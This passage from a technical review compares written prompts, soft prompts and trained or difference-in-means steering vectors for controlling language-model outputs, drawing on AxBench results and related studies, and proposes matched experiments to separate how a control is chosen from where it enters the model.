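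The exact equivalences between prompting and steering either use a separate vector for each position or hold the rest of the model fixed. None of them equates a single reusable steering vector with a prompt.

Researchers could test the last row with existing methods. They would steer a model on several hundred queries, fit one soft prompt to the resulting activations or replies, and compare the soft prompt with steering on new queries. Hu and colleagues came close when they fitted soft prompts to number sequences from steered teacher models, but they aimed to recover a description in words. The test should include a behavior that is hard to request in writing, because a soft prompt that makes a model reply in German may only be doing what a short instruction could do.

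## What comparing prompting with steering measures once prompts are fitted

Most comparisons of prompting with steering test a written instruction against a vector that researchers computed from activations or trained on examples. The instruction and the vector differ both in where they enter the model and in how researchers chose them. With soft prompts, researchers can vary these two differences separately. They could then find that an apparent weakness of steering comes from one way of choosing vectors, or from the advantage that a written description gives prompting.

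### The AxBench comparison

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well different methods make a model bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to unrelated requests. The tests used two layers in each of two Gemma models, with 500 concepts per layer taken from existing labels for sparse-autoencoder features.

For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 replies that included it, and the Gemma model wrote another 72, answering as it normally would. The vector methods learned from these examples. For the written prompt, Wu and colleagues had a language model write an instruction based on the concept's description, then put that instruction before the request.

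A judge model then gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for answering the request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

A reply with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5. A reply with a zero in any category scores zero overall, so a perfect answer that never mentions the bridge gets no credit. For each vector, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths, picked the one that scored best on five requests, and reported its score on five others.

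| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Average over four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.698 | 1.075 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a trained edit along several directions | 0.701 | 0.777 | 0.741 |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.602 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained to detect and steer | 0.633 | 0.630 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.322 | 0.239 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.177 | 0.191 | 0.165 |
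| Vector trained at a fixed strength of 1 | 0.072 | 0.024 | 0.026 |

Wu and colleagues concluded that steering performed much worse than prompting. That was a fair summary for someone choosing among these methods, but the scores can't show that a middle layer is a worse place to intervene than the input, because the methods differ in too many other ways.

One difference is that the model writing the instruction saw a description of the concept, which the judge also used to mark replies, while the vector methods had to infer the concept from 72 examples. GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples with the concept and Gemma wrote those without it, so the difference-in-means vector probably also captured some of the difference between the two models' writing styles.

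The prompt is also text that enters once and adds new positions, while the vectors change a middle layer's activations at every token without adding positions.

Gemma's developers had also trained it to follow instructions, but not to respond to added vectors. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) say in *Steering LLMs?* that this can make the prompting baseline seem unfair. Whether it is unfair depends on the purpose of the comparison. Users benefit from instruction training, so a practical comparison should include it. But it confounds a comparison of insertion points, because the prompt's lead might come from that training. Repeating the test on models without instruction training would help separate the effect of the training from the effect of the insertion point.

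### Large gains at the same insertion point

Later work raised the steering scores without moving the vectors to a different layer, most clearly for the trained vector at the bottom of the table. Bao and colleagues report that, with the layer and loss unchanged, drawing a random steering strength at each training step raised its score on Gemma-2-2B from 0.072 to 0.663, and training the strength together with the vector raised it to 0.736. On Gemma-2-9B, the corresponding scores were 0.024, 0.788 and 0.821.

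Training both together requires care. The program adds z = αv, and each training step changes z by

Δz = (Δα)v + α(Δv) + (Δα)(Δv)

Bao and colleagues conclude that the learning rates of α and v should scale in opposite directions, so that their product stays constant, to keep all three terms at a stable size as the width n of the residual stream grows. They start v with entries of about 1/√n and α at a multiple of √n. For n = 4,096, these are 1/64 and a multiple of 64. The analysis gives only the proportions, so they found the remaining constants by trial on a few concepts.

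Sparse-autoencoder features also scored higher when Arad, Mueller and Belinkov selected them by their effect on the model's output. Bao and colleagues cite their score of 0.546 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with the original 0.191 at that layer.

Jørgensen and Hansen labeled features using the tags on Stack Exchange posts. For example, they labeled a feature "baseball" if it was active mainly in posts with that tag. They also chose a strength for each feature separately. On several forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, though still below prompting. Prompting also scored higher than before, so the new labels may have been easier concepts. But easier concepts alone wouldn't explain why the gap between features and prompts in the concept score had almost closed.

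Much of the original gap therefore came from how researchers chose the vectors. Heyman and Vandeputte's replacement models, which vary the strength by token, even scored higher than written prompts.

### Six kinds of control

The table separates how researchers choose a control from where and when it acts. The entries describe typical use.

| Control | How researchers choose it | Where it enters | Positions | When it acts |
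|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | Write a description | Embedding layer | New | Once |
| Searched hard prompt | Search over tokens to lower a loss | Embedding layer | New | Once |
| Soft prompt | Gradient descent on a loss | Embedding layer | New | Once |
| Difference-in-means vector | Average activations on examples | Middle layer | Existing | At every token |
| Trained vector on prompt tokens only | Gradient descent on a loss | Middle layer | Existing | Once |
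| Trained vector on all tokens | Gradient descent on a loss | Middle layer | Existing | At every token |

"Once" means that the program intervenes only while the model processes the prompt, after which the effect persists through the cache.

A written prompt and a difference-in-means vector differ in every column, while a soft prompt and a trained vector on prompt tokens differ in only two. Researchers can also change the timing, since Prefix Steering applies a difference-in-means vector at as few as one token.

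Studies of these less familiar combinations show which of the differences matter.

### One fitted vector in place of an instruction

In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) trained a single input vector for each of 15 behaviors that a script could check, such as answering in French, writing 50 to 70 words and using only lowercase letters. The vector goes after the user's request.

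They trained each vector to reproduce the effect of a written instruction. The teacher was a frozen model with the instruction, and the student was the same model with the vector. The loss was the KL divergence between their predictions over answers written by a larger model. Each vector started as the average of the instruction's word embeddings.

A steering token is a one-vector soft prompt, despite its name. Radevski and colleagues accept that "postfix tuning" describes how the method works, and they use "steering" to mean controlling a specific property of the output, wherever the control is applied. They also distinguish the method from soft prompts, saying that soft prompts typically train values in every layer, but that describes prefix tuning.

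For single behaviors, the vectors and the instructions performed almost equally. The table shows the percentage of replies that met the requirement.

| Model | Written instruction | Fitted vector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 92.0 | 93.4 | 95.5 |
| Llama 8B | 90.4 | 91.1 | 94.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.2 | 92.7 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.7 | 92.0 | 91.5 |

This comparison replaces a written instruction with a fitted vector while keeping the layer and timing the same, and the results change little. They are similar partly because the loss trained the vector to reproduce the instruction's effects. In the soft-prompt distillation by Zhang and colleagues, the teacher was a different model with better behavior, and the fitted prompt came much closer to the teacher than any written instruction they tried. The benefit of fitting probably depends on whether the training target contains something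 the instruction lacks.

On the Llama models, adding the vector to the instruction raised success by 3.5 to 3.7 points, a gain that is harder to explain as copying. The vector and the instruction apparently failed on somewhat different requests, or reinforced each other where either alone was too weak.

Radevski and colleagues were mainly interested in combining behaviors. Placing two fitted vectors side by side worked poorly, so they trained another vector, which they write as an "and" token, to go between them. They trained it on pairs drawn from 11 behaviors and then tested combinations that included at least one of the other four. On Qwen3-8B, the success rates were:

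| Method | Two behaviors | Three behaviors |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 71.8 | 54.0 |
| Fitted vectors side by side | 62.1 | 33.2 |
| Fitted vectors joined by the word "and" | 66.4 | 47.1 |
| Fitted vectors joined by the trained "and" | 76.9 | 59.5 |
| Trained "and" plus written instructions | 76.3 | 62.9 |

The model can already combine written requirements. Vectors fitted one at a time don't provide this ability, though one more trained vector supplied much of it. That added vector did not extend as well to four behaviors. On Qwen3-14B, the success rate was 64.4 percent with instructions, 53.5 percent with fitted vectors and 67.5 percent with both. The gap between the best and worst orders averaged 60 points for fitted vectors and 19.5 for instructions.

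A difference-in-means baseline met both requirements in only 1.6 percent of replies, even for pairs of familiar behaviors. Its replies averaged 1.1 on a quality scale from 1 to 5, so the added vectors had evidently broken the model's text. We can learn little from such a low score about whether middle layers are a good place to insert vectors. A trained steering vector would have been a more informative baseline, since the input vectors were trained too.

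### A trained vector on four prompt tokens

Bao and colleagues tested two versions of these vectors. One acts at every token, and the other, the prompt-only steering vector, acts only on the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. Both were trained on 72 examples per concept with the same loss, which falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the example replies. The table compares their AxBench scores with the same models' accuracy on grade-school mathematics while the vectors were applied.

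| Method | AxBench: Gemma-2-2B | AxBench: Gemma-2-9B | AxBench: Qwen2.5-32B | Math: Gemma-2-2B | Math: Gemma-2-9B | Math: Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | – | – | – | 79.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 |
| Written prompt | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 | 61.0 | 88.6 | 93.4 |
| Trained vector, all tokens | 0.736 | 0.821 | 0.919 | 10.7 | 8.6 | 6.6 |
| Trained vector, four prompt tokens | 0.758 | 0.859 | 1.049 | 50.5 | 68.4 | 78.2 |

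On AxBench, the prompt-only vector scored slightly higher than the vector applied at every token. The prompt-only vector beat the written prompt on the smallest model, nearly matched it on the largest, and scored well below it on Gemma-2-9B. A preference loss, which rewards the model for favoring a reply with the concept over an ordinary one, raised the prompt-only scores to 0.803, 0.905 and 1.102. With this loss, the prompt-only vector beat the written prompt on Qwen2.5-32B, though Bao and colleagues tested only 100 concepts on that model.

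On Gemma-2-2B, the two trained vectors differ by only 0.022 on AxBench, but the model solved 50.5 percent of the mathematics problems with one and 10.7 percent with the other. Some loss is unavoidable, since working an irrelevant concept into an answer interferes with solving the problem, and the written prompt also lowered accuracy. But AxBench's fluency and relevance scores clearly miss much of the damage. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as controlled damage to the model, and the mathematics results suggest that the timing of an intervention greatly affects how much damage it does.

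The number of positions mattered less than their location. In a smaller test with 10 concepts per model, steering the whole prompt gave the highest concept scores but worse overall scores than steering four tokens. Steering eight tokens was also slightly worse than steering four. The best four were always split between the start and end of the prompt.

In chat models, these tokens belong to the template that surrounds every user message. *Training Prompt-only Steering Vectors in a Principled Manner* points out that their activations are therefore almost the same from one prompt to the next. A single-direction version of LoReFT can adjust to the activation it receives, but because these activations barely vary, it trained nearly identically to the prompt-only vector. The two learned directions had a cosine similarity above 0.96.

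This brings prompt-only steering very close to a soft prompt. The first two template tokens have the same activations for every request, so adding αv to them always produces the same keys and values in later layers, as a soft prompt at the front does. Steering these two tokens differs only in adding the vector at a middle layer and at existing positions. The last two template tokens attend to the request, so their activations can vary.

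Prompt-only steering also has some of a prompt's weaknesses. The concept was harder to maintain on the mathematics prompts, which were about 1,000 tokens long. For Gemma-2-2B, the steering score was 0.36 with the prompt-only vector, 0.66 with the vector at every token and 1.03 with the written prompt. But on Qwen2.5-32B, the prompt-only vector scored 1.04, higher than the 0.75 for the vector at every token.

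When Bao and colleagues changed the requests to tell the model to avoid the concept, written prompts were the easiest to override. Vectors at every token were the most resistant, but prompt-only vectors gave a better compromise between resistance and accuracy on other tasks.

### A matched comparison

Neither Radevski and colleagues nor Bao and colleagues compared a soft prompt with a trained steering vector. Bao and colleagues left out soft prompts and prefixes partly because both draw attention away from the original input. They expected this to make the methods less effective and to harm the model's other abilities. That prediction is reasonable but needs testing. In He and colleagues' translation experiment, removing the competition for attention did not improve the results.

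A fair test would train the soft prompt and the steering vector with the same loss on the same examples, such as Bao and colleagues' 72 replies per concept. It should also match the number of trained values. In a model with d = 4,096, one steering vector has 4,096 values, or 4,097 with a trained strength. A soft prompt of 20 vectors has 81,920, and one of 100 vectors, Lester and colleagues' default, has 409,600. If the 20-vector prompt did better, its extra capacity might be the whole reason. A one-vector soft prompt, with 4,096 values, is a much closer match.

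Extra values don't always help. LoReFT had about eight times as many as a steering vector but scored lower than the prompt-only vector on both Gemma models. Bao and colleagues found that even LoReFT's single-direction version could memorize 72 examples and then fail on new requests. With so few examples, a long soft prompt might lose to one steering vector for the same reason, and that loss wouldn't be evidence about insertion points either.

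The placeholder identity makes it possible to change the layer and the position separately. A one-vector soft prompt is the same as a trained vector added to the embedding of a full stop in front of the request. The program can add a vector to that full stop at layer 10 instead, or to an existing template token at either layer:

| Position | Embedding layer | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|
| New full stop | One-vector soft prompt | Trained vector on a new token |
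| Existing template token | Trained vector on an existing embedding | Prompt-only steering vector |

All four controls have 4,096 trained values and act once. If the two at layer 10 did better, the reason would be depth, and if the two on the full stop did better, it would be the extra position. Depth may well matter, because Subramani and colleagues' vectors worked far better in the middle layers than at the embeddings. Adding the full stop without a trained vector would measure the effect of the extra position alone. Adding the same kind of vector at every generated token would measure the effect of timing.

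Prompt-only steering normally uses one shared vector at four positions. To match it, a soft prompt could use four copies of one trained vector. Or both methods could train a separate vector for each of the four positions, giving each method 16,384 trained values.

Both methods should also get the same amount of tuning. AxBench tried 14 strengths for each vector but only one wording of the written prompt. A matched comparison would try 14 wordings and choose the best one on the same five requests. If the wordings' true scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of 14 would be about 0.17 above the average. Choosing on only five requests would gain less, because a wording could win by luck.

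Tuning done before training also affects the comparison. Bao and colleagues' method doesn't need a search for each vector's strength, but they estimate that it can take 768 additional trial runs beforehand. Trying 14 strengths per vector would take that many runs after about 55 vectors. A soft prompt trained with default settings would be at a disadvantage against vectors tuned this much.

One could test descriptions against examples by having a language model write the instruction after seeing only the 72 replies. Searching for a hard prompt with the same examples and loss would show how much of the remaining difference comes from being restricted to real tokens.

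Finally, researchers should compare side effects at the same level of control. Suppose method A has a concept score of 1.2 and solves 40 percent of the mathematics problems, while method B has a concept score of 0.8 and solves 70 percent. A may harm mathematics more at the same concept score, or it may solve fewer problems only because it was applied more strongly. Reducing A's strength until its concept score is also 0.8, then comparing the mathematics results again, would distinguish these explanations. A written prompt has no strength setting, so researchers would have to vary its wording to get a range of concept scores.

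### What fitting leaves of the contrast

The AxBench results give some support to the view that prompting and steering, once both are fitted, differ only in their insertion point. On Gemma-2-2B, replacing a difference-in-means vector with a trained vector at every token raised the score from 0.297 to 0.736. Restricting the trained vector to four prompt tokens raised it only to 0.758. Changing how the vector was chosen therefore improved the score about 20 times as much as changing which tokens received it, and about 13 times as much on Gemma-2-9B.

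Another result from Bao and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They tried a method that edits the prompt's cached keys and values using averaged differences. Like a prompt, it acts through the cache, but it involves no fitting. It scored 0.180 on Qwen2.5-32B, far below either kind of trained vector, although they used an untuned standard strength and tested fewer concepts.

The insertion point still matters. It had little effect on the AxBench score but a large effect on mathematics, long prompts and resistance to contrary instructions. Bao and colleagues also found that the best direction for a prompt-only vector differs from the best direction for a vector applied at every token. When comparing insertion points, researchers therefore have to fit a new vector for each one instead of reusing the same vector.

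The case for keeping the older categories is that they track differences in use. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) classify methods of adapting a model by what they change. Fine-tuning changes weights, prompting changes the input, and steering changes activations as the model runs. They group soft prompts with adapters and LoRA under parameter-efficient fine-tuning, and treat steering as a separate group. They rate each method on eight criteria, using results from earlier studies. A plus marks a commonly reported strength, a minus a regular limitation, and a zero mixed or missing evidence.

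| Criterion | Written prompt | Soft prompt | LoRA | Difference in means | Trained steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0 | + | + | + | + |
| Generalization | 0 | + | + | 0 | + |
| Specificity (few side effects) | 0 | 0 | 0 | + | + |
| Compute efficiency | + | + | + | + | 0 |
| Data efficiency | + | 0 | 0 | + | 0 |
| Ease of combination | + | + | + | 0 | 0 |
| Usability | + | − | − | 0 | 0 |
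| Reversibility | + | + | + | + | + |

Soft prompts and LoRA have identical ratings, which supports grouping them together. Soft prompts differ from written prompts on four criteria and from trained steering on four others. For someone deciding what to use, a soft prompt seems closer to fine-tuning than to typing an instruction, because it needs training data, a loss and access to gradients.

But trained steering needs all of these too. Ostermann and colleagues seem to classify soft prompts by how researchers obtain them and steering by where it acts. Trained steering vectors would belong with soft prompts if both were classified by training, and soft prompts would belong with prompting if both were classified by where they act, since soft prompts change the input and leave the weights alone. Ostermann and colleagues also list not having to compute gradients as one practical advantage of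 steering, which is true of difference in means but not of trained vectors.

Ostermann and colleagues call their ratings indicative rather than definitive, and they apply uneven standards in some of them. Soft prompts get a plus for compute efficiency because they have few trained values, while trained steering gets a zero because it requires gradient descent, though both methods have few trained values and require gradient descent. The plus for specificity is hard to reconcile with the mathematics scores of vectors at every token. The plus for combining soft prompts needs qualification, since plain concatenation worked badly for Radevski and colleagues.

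Compute is a weak reason for distinguishing prompting from steering, because the share a prompt adds depends on the length of the context. Bao and colleagues calculate that a 100-token instruction before a 20-token request accounts for about 84 percent of the compute used to process the prompt. According to *On representation steering*, the same instruction adds only 0.06 percent to the compute used to generate a token when the context is 4,096 tokens long. A one-vector soft prompt would avoid most of the added compute even in the first case.

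Differences in what people can do with each control are more durable. A user can read a written instruction to see what it is meant to do, and can reword it without training anything. To change what a soft prompt or a trained steering vector does, a user would have to train a new one or add a written instruction. A difference-in-means vector falls in between, since making a new one takes only new examples and a few runs of the model. In this respect soft prompts are closer to trained steering vectors than to written prompts, wherever the vectors enter the model.
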